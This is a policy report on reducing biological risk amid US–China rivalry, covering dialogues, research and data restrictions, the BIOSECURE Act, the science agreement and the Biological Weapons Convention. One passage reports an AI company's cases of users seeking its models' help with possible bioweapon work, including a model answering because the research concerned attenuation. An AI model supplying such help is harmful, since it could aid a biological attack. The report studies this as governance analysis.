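# Reducing biological risk under US–China rivalry: which scientific and diplomatic channels still work

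## The risks, the two countries and the channels between them

The United States and China are the two largest powers in biotechnology, and they compete in trade, technology and military strength. Both would suffer in a serious epidemic, whatever started it. Neither could keep one out alone, because pathogens (viruses, bacteria and other agents that cause disease) travel with people and goods, and because the first useful information about an outbreak comes from the place where it began.

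Specialists in both countries accept that neither can manage biological risk alone. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA) run an unofficial dialogue on biosecurity. In their *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation* (2026), they call preventing the misuse of biology "a challenge that no country can manage alone". A workshop at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government weapons laboratory, reached a broader conclusion in March 2026. According to Buchanan, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Biosecurity 2026*, participants held that no state can fully detect an outbreak, trace its cause or respond to it in isolation, whether the outbreak is natural, accidental or deliberate. Part of the trouble is that causing harm takes less effort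 than remedying it, because a pathogen copies itself, while people have to develop a vaccine, manufacture it and give it to one person at a time.

The United States and the Soviet Union both worked to eradicate smallpox during the Cold War. *Advancing U.S.-China Coordination amid Strategic Competition*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts this down to self-interest. The Soviet Union kept importing cases from its neighbours, and the United States was spending heavily on a vaccine with sometimes severe side effects.

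### Four kinds of biological risk

A natural outbreak typically begins when a pathogen passes from animals to people. The Livermore participants expected more of these outbreaks, partly because people keep moving into the habitats of wild animals. In a laboratory accident, a pathogen escapes containment, for example through an infected worker or a failed filter. High-containment laboratories, which handle the most dangerous agents, are multiplying worldwide, and there are no international standards for their safety levels.

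There are few recorded cases of biological misuse by non-state actors, meaning people or groups acting without a government. Members of the Rajneeshee religious movement carried out a biological attack in Oregon in 1984, and letters carrying anthrax went through the US mail in 2001. The Livermore panel on terrorism thought the threat was low because large groups with the means mostly prefer explosives, which everyone notices and can trace to them, while the few apocalyptic sects that might want mass death are too small to build a weapon. The panel doubted that AI would change this much, but another panel at the same workshop warned that AI tools may lower the barriers and help an attacker find or improve an agent. The case for treating non-state misuse as urgent depends heavily on the second panel's view.

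Finally, a government may develop pathogens or toxins as weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, forbids this but has no inspection system.

The two governments have most in common on the misuse of pathogens by non-state actors. Terrorists with a pathogen would threaten both countries, and since they work for neither government, US and Chinese representatives can discuss the problem without accusing each other. The statement by NTI and CACDA focuses on non-state actors, and none of its seven recommendations deals with state weapons programmes.

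Accidents and natural outbreaks are shared concerns until one happens. In 2019, about 100 American and Chinese experts and officials met in Washington to discuss the oversight of advanced biology, and their worries included laboratory accidents and bioterrorism, according to *U.S., Chinese scientists call for collaboration to ensure biosafety, biosecurity* (2019), a report by China's state broadcaster, CGTN. But after an outbreak, the country where it started has reasons to withhold embarrassing facts, and its rival has reasons to assign blame. This happened with COVID-19. CSIS concludes that the quarrel over its origins undermined any attempt to pool resources for a vaccine.

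The two governments are in direct dispute over state programmes. The State Department's (2025) annual report on compliance with arms-control agreements has a separate section on China under the BWC. According to The Washington Times (2025), the department complains that nobody ever verified the dismantling of an offensive Chinese programme that ran from the early 1950s to at least the late 1980s. In *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs maintains that the country has consistently stood for the complete prohibition of all weapons of mass destruction. Russia and China have alleged that the United States conducts biological warfare work through Cooperative Threat Reduction, a US programme for securing dangerous weapons and materials abroad. The Livermore participants called this disinformation.

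Drawing on published US assessments, the Livermore participants judged China almost certainly capable of making biological weapons, but they found it unclear whether China has a stockpile and even less clear whether it would use one. Some doubted the size of the threat because little public evidence corroborates it. They noted that a 2020 Chinese defence paper disclaimed any interest in offensive weapons and that China has been silent on the subject since. China may be silent because it is hiding a new programme or because nothing has changed. This uncertainty creates the conditions for a security dilemma, in which one state's defensive steps look threatening to another and prompt a response that leaves both less safe.

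Diplomats can't count on discussing the less sensitive risks first and leaving the most sensitive one for later, because the different kinds of risk can look identical at first. Buchanan and colleagues describe a biological crisis that begins with an unexplained cluster of illness or unusual crop losses, followed by a long period in which nobody is sure of the origin or the intent. Officials who have only discussed terrorists with each other may then have to ask about each other's laboratories.

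### Dual-use research, safety and norms

Suspicion is hard to dispel in biology because so much of the work is dual-use, meaning that it has a legitimate purpose but someone could also use the results to cause harm. Vaccine developers, for example, must grow a pathogen and learn how it causes disease, and a weapons team needs much of the same knowledge. An outsider looking at a laboratory may find it hard to tell which kind of work it does.

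Biosafety guards against accidents, as when a sealed room with filtered air keeps a virus from reaching the technician or the street outside. Biosecurity guards against theft and deliberate misuse, as when a company that makes DNA to order checks the sequence and the customer before shipping (synthesis screening). Many writers also use "biosecurity" to cover natural outbreaks. NTI reported that when it and CACDA brought together more than 20 American and Chinese experts for one of their biosecurity dialogues, the experts spent part of the discussion defining key terms.

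A norm is a shared expectation about what people or states should not do. Some norms are also law, as the one against biological weapons is under the BWC. Others rest mainly on public statements, such as the position of NTI and CACDA that nobody should ever create mirror life, a hypothetical organism built from molecules of the opposite handedness to those in all known life. It is uncertain how much norms restrain behavior. Armies and terrorists have almost never used biological agents, and the Livermore participants admitted that they had no good explanation. The taboo may be stronger than people presume, or attackers may expect more from other weapons. The participants did agree that the norm is in better shape than the institutions meant to monitor and apply it.

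### The relationship since 1979

President Jimmy Carter and the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping signed a science and technology agreement on 31 January 1979, weeks after their countries established diplomatic relations. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024) identifies it as the first major agreement between the two governments. China joined the BWC in 1984. Scientific ties grew over the following decades, and as late as 2015 the White House called the scope of cooperation with China unprecedented. By 2017 the White House's national security strategy described China as a challenger to American power, and the 2018 extension of the science agreement included amendments to address US complaints about intellectual property and forced technology transfer. The COVID-19 pandemic then brought travel restrictions and mutual blame. The science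 agreement lapsed in August 2024, and the two governments renewed it that December for five years. CSIS's *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete* discusses the renewal alongside the trade war of 2025 and a State Department threat that year to "aggressively revoke" Chinese students' visas. Relations between the two countries' leaders warmed in 2026. President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November, with another meeting expected at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

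American voters appear to support working with China on catastrophic risks, even though most Americans view the country unfavourably. In May 2024, 81 per cent of Americans held an unfavourable view of China, according to figures cited by CSIS. NTI (2026) reports that nearly 80 per cent of registered voters told the pollster YouGov that working with China against catastrophic nuclear, AI and bioterrorism threats serves US national security. NTI helped commission that poll and favours such work, so the question's wording should be treated with some caution.

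### Three tracks

Diplomats sort talks into tracks by who takes part. Track I talks are between governments. In May 2024, for example, American and Chinese envoys met in Geneva for their first official bilateral talks on AI, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024). Track 1.5 talks include both private experts and officials, who attend in an unofficial capacity. A US–China dialogue on nuclear strategy used this format from 2004 to 2019, and NTI credits it with frank exchanges between serving officials, retired officials and think-tank specialists. Track II talks exclude serving officials. The biosecurity dialogue run by NTI and CACDA is Track II, and NTI says its November 2025 session in Beijing led to the joint statement of February 2026.

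In unofficial talks, people who don't speak for a government can suggest an idea, or explain why their side holds a position, without committing anyone. They can also keep talking when officials stop. NTI wrote in 2026 that strategic competition had derailed official US–China engagement on nuclear security, but experts from the two countries still met on the subject outside Beijing that July.

The weakness of Track II meetings is that their private discussions don't affect policy until someone reports them outside the meeting. Specialists at the United States Institute of Peace (USIP) call the ways of doing this "transfer mechanisms". These can be confidential briefings for officials, memos, or sometimes speeches or newspaper articles. CSIS warns that without them, Track II meetings become "salons for admiring problems".

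A lot of contact between the two countries happens outside the diplomatic tracks. In this report, "channel" also covers joint research projects, treaties, codes of conduct for scientists, and national laws that place the same requirements on companies in both countries.

### Four tests

The same four questions apply to every channel:

1. Does it keep meeting, or keep operating, when relations are bad?
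2. Do the two sides agree on a text?
3. Does anyone change their conduct at home, for example through a law, a funding rule or a laboratory's daily practice?
4. Does it carry information in a crisis, when the facts are incomplete and possibly embarrassing?

Biological risk falls directly only when people change their conduct or share information in a crisis. Meetings and agreed texts help because they may make those two outcomes more likely. But success at any one of the four is weak evidence of success at another, because different people have to act and bear the burden. A dialogue can continue if its organisers find money, visas and willing guests. A text requires delegates to agree on wording, and vague wording is the easiest to agree on. To change conduct, legislators, ministries, funders or laboratory heads must accept some expense or delay, and most of them never attended the talks.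 In a crisis, an official has to give bad news quickly to a rival who may exploit it.

Long-running dialogues between the two countries are fairly common. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American non-profit, and a Chinese foundation held their 15th annual security dialogue in October 2025, during the trade war (*NCUSCR Conducts U.S.-China Strategic Security Dialogue and Meetings with Senior Chinese Officials*, 2025). A parallel dialogue on healthcare held its ninth session in June 2024, the first in person in China since 2019, and produced the *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on Healthcare Consensus Agreement* (2025). The two militaries held their annual talks on maritime safety in Shanghai in November 2026 and agreed on an agenda for 2027, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026). The survival of these dialogues mainly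 shows that neither government objects enough to stop them. Regular meetings have some value because they keep people acquainted, but they can continue every year without changing anything outside the meetings.

Official contact between the two countries sometimes breaks down, and the subject makes a difference. In 2020 Chinese officials, citing technical problems, did not appear for a video conference with US counterparts about suspected violations of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the first such refusal in four years, according to The Washington Times (2021).

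Written texts and actual conduct can also diverge. NTI and CACDA urge mandatory synthesis screening, but neither organisation can require anything of a DNA manufacturer. Scientists can agree on a code of conduct that laboratories then ignore. Leaders can also reach an understanding without a written text. After the Shenzhen meeting, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement released after the talks included this. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) carried the Chinese account, in which Xi said more loosely that AI should always remain under human control. Without shared wording, the two sides may later differ over what they promised.

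A change in domestic policy counts for more, but it is harder to attribute to any channel. Either government may tighten its laboratory rules for its own reasons, so the order of events and the reasons officials give are important evidence. The two countries could also become safer by adopting similar rules without ever discussing them.

Evidence is most limited on the sharing of crisis information. At their September 2026 summit, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported. In mid-November it was still not operational, and the two sides were relying largely on direct contact between senior officials, according to Reuters reporting relayed by VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Disease is a different matter from AI incidents, but a hotline for outbreaks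 would face the same delay between announcement and first use. Such channels are also hard to test, because crises are rare and a drill can't reproduce the temptation to stay quiet. The largest real test in biology so far was COVID-19.

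## How rivalry restricts joint science

Joint research is the oldest channel between the two countries, and it has probably done more for public health than any other. CSIS credits it with a decades-long study that helped prevent millions of birth defects, flu surveillance that improved the seasonal vaccine, and work that helped keep China from becoming a hotspot for HIV/AIDS. It also matters for biological risk because collaborators learn what goes on in each other's laboratories.

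Rivalry weakens joint science in stages. Because so much biology is dual-use, officials judge a rival's laboratories partly by their existing view of the rival, which a dispute over trade or AI can worsen. Governments then restrict contact, and scientists often withdraw further than the rules require to protect their careers. Each country sees less of the other's work, so its officials have less evidence to check their suspicions against. There is good evidence that governments restricted contact and that scientists withdrew. The claims that other disputes increase suspicion of a rival's laboratories, and that lost contact increases it further, rest more on theory.

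### Suspicion and the security dilemma

Nathan Paxton, a senior director in NTI's biological programme, set out the theory in *Trump-Xi Summit*, an essay NTI published on 24 September 2026 during Xi's visit to Washington. Paxton starts with the dual-use problem and a recent example. That month the AI company Anthropic had published cases in which people used its models for work that could support the development of a biological weapon. To judge their intentions, the company combined technical signs, such as whether a pathogen could cause a pandemic, with social ones, such as the user's country and whether the user had hidden their identity. In one case the model gave a user information because the research was explicitly about attenuation, which means weakening a pathogen, as some vaccine makers do. Anthropic still had to infer its users' purpose even though it could read their questions,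 which is far more than one government usually sees of another's laboratories. Since one of its clues was the user's country, politics can enter even a technical judgement.

Judging a state is even harder. Paxton argues that a government's interest in biological weapons arises from its long-term strategy, well before laboratory work begins, and can change with that strategy.

Paxton then draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued that leaders act more on their reading of ambiguous signals than on objective facts. Jervis held that they generally assume the worst of each other, and that suspicion in one area of a rivalry spreads to others. Paxton applies this to AI, where American politicians and executives want to keep the US lead and keep China from sharing the gains, while leading figures in the field give AI a 10 to 25 per cent chance of ending humanity. A Chinese official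 who believes both things would conclude that a rival wants sole control of something that could kill everyone. The official might then also become more suspicious of American intentions in biology, even though American biology laboratories have changed nothing.

A security dilemma can start even if neither country wants a biological weapon. Suppose American officials, worried about a hidden Chinese programme, fund more research on defences against engineered pathogens and close their databases to Chinese scientists. Chinese officials see a rival doing more work on dangerous agents and sharing less of it. They respond with more defensive research and tighter controls on foreigners, which the Americans take as confirmation of the hidden programme.

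In a 1978 article, Jervis argued that the security dilemma is worst when outsiders can't tell defence from offence and attacking is easier than defending. Biology clearly meets the first condition, but it is less clear that it meets the second. A pathogen spreads more easily than a vaccine, but Paxton points out that biological weapons are slow and unpredictable, and a state might not find them useful.

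The theory also assumes that neither side means to attack. If one government has an offensive programme, which outsiders can't rule out, the other is right to be suspicious, and reassurance would be a mistake. Paxton's account of Chinese thinking is also conditional, since it describes what China "may" conclude from American statements about AI.

Both governments have taken publicly verifiable steps in science policy. Simon and Wagner describe a spiral in this area in *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads*, published in November 2025 by the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours diplomatic engagement. In their account, American restrictions persuade the Chinese that Washington wants to hold their country back, and Americans then see China's drive for self-reliance as hostile.

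### American restrictions on people and funding

In 2011 Congress passed the Wolf Amendment, which barred the space agency NASA from funding bilateral work with China. Scrutiny widened in late 2018, when the Justice Department launched the China Initiative to counter economic espionage. According to the Quincy Institute, investigators focused on universities and often pursued failures to disclose ties on grant forms, many of them minor paperwork errors, rather than proven theft. The department ended the programme in 2022 after widespread criticism. Over the same period the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, investigated scientists over undisclosed links to Chinese institutions, and dozens resigned under pressure or retired early. Critics said NIH and the FBI disproportionately targeted researchers of Chinese descent.

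A 2020 US presidential proclamation barred graduate students and researchers tied to "military-civil fusion", China's policy of putting civilian research to military use. The number of new Chinese graduate students in sensitive fields fell from over 30,000 a year in the early 2010s to fewer than 20,000 by 2023.

Supporters of these measures say that China exploits academic openness. In 2024 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party described research cooperation as cover for a system that transfers critical US technologies to China, including to blacklisted organizations linked to its military. The complaint has some basis. The Congressional Research Service reports that US patent officials identified more than 400 Chinese patents in 2017 that came from projects under the two governments' science agreement and brought no commercial benefit to the United States.

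Since 2025, US agencies have relied less on investigating individuals and more on closing off whole categories of work. NIH (2025) ended traditional foreign subawards, in which an American grant-holder passes part of a grant to a partner abroad. For applications due from 25 January 2026, the foreign part of a project must be an independent subproject under a new type of grant. The rule covers partners in every country, and NIH adopted it for national security and because it could not see clearly where its money went overseas.

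Other rules single out China. On 23 July 2026 the Pentagon updated its Section 1286 list of foreign institutions that it considers a threat to US-funded research. The list has 130 entries, 88 of them Chinese, and now includes Fudan University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, two leading civilian universities. From fiscal year 2026 the Pentagon cannot fund fundamental research that involves collaboration with any listed institution, according to The Standard's *US blacklists Fudan Shanghai Jiao Tong universities over national security fears*. The Pentagon says the listed institutions increase the risk that American research will be misappropriated. China's commerce ministry objected that Washington had overstretched the concept of national security and promised "necessary measures", according to China Daily's *US urged to end research cooperation curbs* (2026).

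The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research across most fields, went further in 2026 and decided to bar every scientist it funds from collaborating with nearly all Chinese research institutions and their employees. It had previously tried to balance the risks of such work against the benefits, according to a report in the journal Science excerpted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists*.

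It is unclear how far a 2026 government-wide policy on high-risk life sciences research restricts work with China. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* describes a ban on federal support for research "conducted in or involving countries or entities of concern". The University of California, San Francisco's *NIH Announces U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* refers more narrowly to "certain research" in those countries. The broad reading would rule out a federally funded bird flu study with a Chinese partner, while the narrow reading might allow one.

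### Data and samples

From 4 April 2025, NIH closed its controlled-access data repositories to institutions in China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela, according to its *Implementation Update* (2025). These repositories hold patient-level information that researchers must apply to use. The ban covered 21 databases on subjects such as genetic variation and cancer, and it also halted projects that used them and had collaborators in those countries, according to a news report reproduced in the University of Marburg's *Researchers from China and five other ‘countries of concern’ barred* (2025).

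Four days later, a Justice Department rule took effect that prohibits Americans from knowingly making certain transfers of sensitive personal data to the same countries. From 24 October 2025, NIH banned sharing human samples whose collection, storage or use it supports, with limited exceptions, according to Ropes & Gray's *National Institutes of Health Announces New Restrictions* (2025).

NIH says its sample policy is meant to protect Americans' health data from "foreign adversary misuse". This concern is bipartisan. In February 2024, President Joe Biden signed the order that led to the Justice Department rule, and the Trump administration put the rule into effect.

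### The BIOSECURE Act

The BIOSECURE Act, which became law on 18 December 2025, restricts suppliers but doesn't ban joint research. Once its prohibitions begin, federal agencies may not buy biotechnology equipment or services from a "biotechnology company of concern", contract with firms that use them in federal work, or pay for them through grants and loans. The equipment and services include sequencing machines, reagents, data platforms and contract manufacturing, according to Mondaq's *BIOSECURE And The Shift To Secure Biotech Supply Chains*. A university laboratory with a federal grant could keep a listed company's sequencer but couldn't use it on the federally funded project.

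A version of the BIOSECURE Act introduced in 2024 named five Chinese companies, including the sequencing firm BGI and WuXi AppTec, which does research and manufacturing for drug companies. The version that passed names none, according to *BIOSECURE Act Enacted* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray. The White House budget office will decide which companies to list. It can list a biotechnology company that the Pentagon already counts as a Chinese military company, a group that includes BGI, MGI, Complete Genomics and Novogene. It can also list a biotechnology company if it finds that the company acts for or is controlled by a foreign adversary and poses a security risk. This second route doesn't require a Pentagon listing, according to the National Law Review's *BIOSECURE Act Update*.

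A Pentagon listing can rest on weak evidence and still do a company serious harm, as WuXi AppTec's case shows. The Pentagon listed the company in June 2026, citing a 5.32 per cent stake held by a fund of China's state aviation company. That figure was the share of the fund's own portfolio invested in WuXi AppTec, and the fund owned only about 0.001 per cent of the company. Within weeks of the listing, customers cancelled contracts and moved their work to competitors. A federal court blocked the listing on 7 August, and the Pentagon removed the company in November, but it may list it again on other grounds.

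The act's prohibitions do not apply yet. The budget office must publish its first list by 18 December 2026. If agencies use all the time the law allows, the prohibitions will begin in mid to late 2028 and existing contracts will be protected until about 2033, according to Legal 500's *The Double Helix Bind* (2026). Congress allowed the long transition because American companies depend heavily on Chinese suppliers. In a 2024 industry survey of 124 biopharmaceutical companies, 79 per cent had at least one contract or product with a Chinese-based or Chinese-owned manufacturer. On 22 October 2026, the Treasury announced a separate proposed rule that would bar covered US investments in Chinese biotechnology.

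Supporters of BIOSECURE fear that foreign adversaries will use laboratory equipment and data services to obtain Americans' genetic information or gain a hold over supply chains, according to the law firm K&L Gates' *BIOSECURE Act* (2026). The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which Congress set up, makes the fullest case for a tougher policy. In a December 2025 paper, it argued that China had spent 20 years building a complete biotechnology industry, helped by "non-market practices and brute force economics", and warned that research and jobs would move to China without swift action, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *NSCEB Assesses Future Of U.S.-China Biotechnology Competition* (2025). The commission also wants the United States and its allies to align their export controls so that an adversary can't buy equipment from whichever country has the loosest rules.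 NSCEB's *Protect Biotechnology with U.S. Allies and Partners* gives misuse by adversaries as one reason. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the proposed investment ban as a step towards medicines "researched, developed, and made in America", according to the committee's *New Biotech Investment Rules Help Stop CCP Takeover of Medicine Supply Chains* (2026).

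Most of this case concerns theft, personal data and industrial dependence. Dependence does affect biological risk, since a country that relies on its rival for medicines could lose its supply in a pandemic. But officials did not design most of these measures around pathogens, so the measures do not distinguish research that makes an outbreak more likely from research that helps stop one. A ban on working with Fudan University, for example, covers flu surveillance as well as risky experiments.

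### Chinese restrictions

China put human genetic material under national control before the United States did. The State Council's Regulations on the Management of Human Genetic Resources, in force since July 2019, cover samples such as blood and tissue and the data derived from them. Foreign organisations may not collect or store this material in China, or send it abroad themselves. They may use it only with a Chinese partner, and joint projects generally need government approval. The stated aims are to protect public health, national security and the public interest. NIH's reasoning in 2025 was similar, in that both governments treat their citizens' genetic data as something a rival could exploit.

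China's 2021 Data Security Law covers all kinds of data and lets the government control the export of any data it classes as important. CSIS reports that working with data in China has become harder since then.

Other restrictions have come without a published rule. According to the Congressional Research Service, critics of the bilateral science agreement point to reports that China withheld influenza strains the United States needed for its vaccines. In 2019 China also cut off access to US-funded coronavirus work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology.

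Chinese scientists face career risks as well. By 2019, surveys had found them increasingly reluctant to submit grant proposals with American partners. Many feared delays, damage to their reputations or accusations of disloyalty, according to a Quincy Institute paper. One of its authors has observed that even elite scientists who used to favour cooperation now consider it risky to speak up for it. Some universities have quietly discouraged their staff from writing papers with Americans on sensitive subjects. This evidence is weaker than a published list of banned institutions, but informal pressure is rarely better documented.

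### How scientists withdraw

American scientists face similar pressure, much of it from their own universities. NIH's rules on "foreign components" are an example. A foreign component is any significant scientific part of an NIH-funded project that takes place outside the United States, even if no money goes abroad. According to Advance-CTR's *NIH Issues Clarification on Foreign Components, Co-Authorship, and Publication Rules* (2026), NIH said in a notice on 27 May 2026 that this definition had not changed, and reminded researchers of strict rules on co-authorship and on citing grants. NIH also says that international collaboration is allowed and often valuable.

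Universities have responded with caution. UCSF's *NIH Enforcement* warns that a wrong grant citation in a paper may create an undisclosed foreign component and trigger an inquiry. In July 2026 the university added its own certification for foreign collaborations. Science, as relayed by R&D World, reported that one NIH institute went beyond the written rules and told research centres to promise that American authors of certain papers would not work with their foreign co-authors again.

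The Pentagon's list has a similar effect. The department has warned universities that working with a listed institution could harm their eligibility for future federal funding, according to Times Higher Education's *Threat to US-China partnerships ‘damaging for both’*. The University of Illinois then told its researchers to exercise "extreme caution" before any collaboration with listed institutions, formal or informal. Even a professor without Pentagon funding may decide that a Chinese partner isn't worth the trouble. Discouraging informal contact is a particular problem in biology, because a scientist might first learn of an accident or an odd cluster of infections from a colleague's message.

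### What the co-authorship figures show

The number of joint papers is the best available measure of how rivalry has affected joint science. From 2005 to 2017 the number of papers with both American and Chinese authors grew at double-digit annual rates, and no other pair of countries matched it. The annual total peaked at about 55,000 in 2017 and fell to about 45,000 in 2022, according to NSF figures cited by the Quincy Institute. Data from the analytics company Clarivate show a similar fall of nearly 20 per cent from 2017 to 2024.

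| Partner of US authors | Change in joint papers, 2017–2024 |
|---|---|
| China | down nearly 20% |
| European Union | up 21% |
| Japan | roughly unchanged |
| India | nearly doubled |

American scientists clearly did not turn away from foreign partners in general, and CSIS reports that Chinese scientists kept writing more papers with Europeans. The pandemic's travel restrictions therefore can't explain the whole fall. Something specific to US–China relations probably contributed. The timing fits the China Initiative, but it fits the general worsening of relations equally well.

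The decline was uneven. Simon and Wagner used the Scopus database to compare the subjects of joint papers over ten years. Papers on genetic associations and epidemiology rose by 78 per cent, liver disease by 56 per cent and single-cell studies of gene activity by 39 per cent. Papers on advanced neural networks and on wireless communication each fell by about 54 per cent. Simon and Wagner see a deliberate narrowing in strategically sensitive fields. That fits AI and wireless technology, but joint papers on water treatment and urban transport also fell by about 46 per cent each, and neither is an obvious security concern. All these topics are the ones that changed most, so they don't show what happened in a typical field. The ten-year comparison also starts before the 2017 peak, so papers on a topic could have increased over the decade but declined since that peak.

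Co-authorship counts have other weaknesses. A paper written by one person with posts in both countries can count as a US–China collaboration, so if NIH's investigations led people to give up second posts, the count would fall even if no collaboration had ended. Chinese scientists are also publishing more in Chinese-language journals, which international databases may miss. The counts leave out shared data, visits and private warnings, so they can't show whether scientists would tell each other about an accident.

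The biggest problem is delay. Papers often appear years after the work begins, so figures that end in 2024 can't reflect the restrictions of 2025 and 2026. Genetic epidemiology, the field that grew most, may be one of the first to shrink, because it relies on large collections of human genetic data and NIH has since closed its own collections to Chinese institutions.

Business ties have held up better. Wu (2026) reported in *At BIO, tension over China biotech deal regulation looms* that American and Chinese biotechnology firms had publicly announced nearly 100 agreements between the start of 2025 and June 2026. But companies sharing a drug candidate have little reason to discuss laboratory accidents, so these deals are a poor substitute for contact between infectious-disease researchers.

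### Less knowledge of each other's work

The Quincy Institute warns that the United States may lose more knowledge of Chinese science than China loses of American science. Chinese scientists can still read openly published American research, while Americans are losing the joint projects through which they used to learn early of Chinese advances.

Losing joint research probably has a limited effect on the detection of weapons work, because a government with a secret programme would keep it out of joint projects, and friendly scientists might never notice it. Joint work is more useful for understanding the large civilian field in which accidents happen and natural outbreaks first come to light. It also gives outsiders some idea of what normal research looks like, which helps them recognise unusual activity.

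In early 2020, scientists could share the new coronavirus's sequence more easily than a laboratory's records. Chinese scientists sequenced the genome in January and made it public, and many valuable studies with American co-authors quickly followed. But American funders had already lost access to the coronavirus work they were supporting in Wuhan, and the laboratory doing that work later became central to the dispute over the pandemic's origin.

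### The science and technology agreement

The 1979 science agreement is the official framework for joint research by the US and Chinese governments, but it does not require any particular project. According to the Congressional Research Service, about 30 protocols between agencies and 40 sub-agreements fall under it, in fields such as health, agriculture and energy, and a joint commission of senior officials is supposed to meet every year to plan the work.

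The December 2024 renewal made the agreement narrower and more detailed. CSIS identifies three main changes, all made at American request. First, the agreement now covers only work between the two governments. Earlier versions also applied to universities and students, and China had treated them as support for all kinds of scientific cooperation. Second, under the new text, neither side should arbitrarily detain researchers or stop them from leaving the country. Third, a new annex requires openness and reciprocity in sharing data from joint work.

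The State Department said the updated US–China science and technology agreement covers only basic research and does not support the development of critical and emerging technologies, including AI and quantum computing, according to ABC News' *US updates a science and technology pact with China*. The US government's list of such technologies includes biotechnology, so joint work on securing engineered organisms might not qualify, though disease surveillance still should.

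Specialists disagree about how useful the new text is. The Quincy Institute sees it as a foundation for managed cooperation because it requires reciprocity and provides for a binding way to settle disputes. China IPR's *The Revised US-China Science and Technology Agreement* (2025), a commentary from a specialist blog on Chinese intellectual property, calls it "a narrow and weak bridge", though better than none. It objects that where the English text makes joint work subject to each country's "regulations", the Chinese version uses a word for a lower grade of rule, which might let officials override the agreement's ownership terms with a minor decree. The commentary also criticizes the agreement for no longer covering private researchers, who are often more exposed than government scientists when relations are bad.

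There is little sign that the two governments have used the agreement since renewing it. Neither appears to have announced a meeting of the joint commission. In April 2025 the press reported that the State Department would close the office responsible for such agreements. *Shifting tech landscape* (2026), a survey of scientific ties by the Chinese state media outlet ECNS, lists public health, environmental science and disaster prevention among the fields still open to cooperation. Its recent examples are forums, a teaching seminar and student exchanges, and it names no joint research project under the agreement. Agencies may be running small projects without publicity, but a substantial programme would probably have produced more public evidence.

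Warmer relations between the leaders haven't changed this so far. Junmin Wang, a sociologist at the University of Memphis, judged the May 2026 summit in Beijing "almost unfruitful" for science and technology in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives China's list of results from the September summit. The list includes a dialogue on AI but doesn't mention the science agreement. By contrast, the United States extended its science agreement with Japan indefinitely in 2026, with a focus on critical and emerging technologies, which its agreement with China excludes.

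## The Biological Weapons Convention

Unlike the science agreement, which lapsed in 2024, the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has no expiry date. It entered into force on 26 March 1975. In *Commemorating the 50th Anniversary of the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025), US Secretary of State Marco Rubio called this a historic step toward eliminating biological weapons. By May 2025 the treaty had 189 member states, including China and the United States, and only eight countries had not joined.

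The treaty brings American and Chinese diplomats together in Geneva several times a year, even when relations are bad. But its members decide everything by unanimous agreement, so Russia, Iran or any other member can block a proposal that the United States and China both support.

### What the treaty requires

Article I bans members from developing, producing, stockpiling or keeping any biological agent or toxin, except in types and quantities that a peaceful purpose justifies. Specialists call this the general purpose criterion. A laboratory may keep a little anthrax to test a vaccine, but a government that grows far more than its vaccine work needs is breaking the treaty. Because the article doesn't list specific agents, it also covers pathogens that nobody has discovered or designed yet. But the ban depends on purpose, which is hard to judge from outside when research is dual-use.

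Article II requires members to destroy any weapons they have or convert them to peaceful use. Article III forbids them from helping anyone else obtain such weapons, and Article IV requires them to enforce the ban at home, against companies and individuals as well as their own armies. Members who suspect a violation can call for consultations under Article V, and Article VII commits members to helping the victim of an attack.

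In return for giving up biological weapons, members have a right under Article X to take part in "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes. *BWC Article X* (2025), a preprint, points out that no protocol or institution supports the article, so each state decides for itself what it requires.

The BWC has only a small Implementation Support Unit at the UN in Geneva, while the chemical weapons treaty has an organisation with its own inspectors. In 2025 the unit estimated that one extra series of meetings, lasting 20 days a year, would cost about $600,000. That is roughly 30 per cent of the treaty's annual budget, according to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025), a collection of daily reports by Richard Guthrie, who has covered these meetings since 2006.

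The members hold a review conference every five years to assess how the treaty is working, consider new science and adopt a final document. They also meet briefly each December. Some delegations insist that only a review conference can make decisions, so a proposal that fails at one may have to wait five years for the next.

Members are supposed to submit a yearly declaration about relevant laboratories and activities. The 1986 review conference introduced these confidence-building measures to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". Participation rose from 106 declarations in 2023 to 113 in 2024 and 117 by early December 2025, but more than a third of members still sent nothing. Bhutan's delegate said the main obstacle for small states was a lack of resources rather than of political will. Members can keep their declarations from the public, and the forms require too little detail to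 show whether a state is complying. Because the declarations are annual, they are also of little use in a crisis.

### How one objection becomes a veto

Under the treaty's consensus rule, any one of the 189 members can block a decision by objecting, though members may accept a text they don't like. The rule protects small states from being outvoted and makes governments more likely to carry out what they have accepted.

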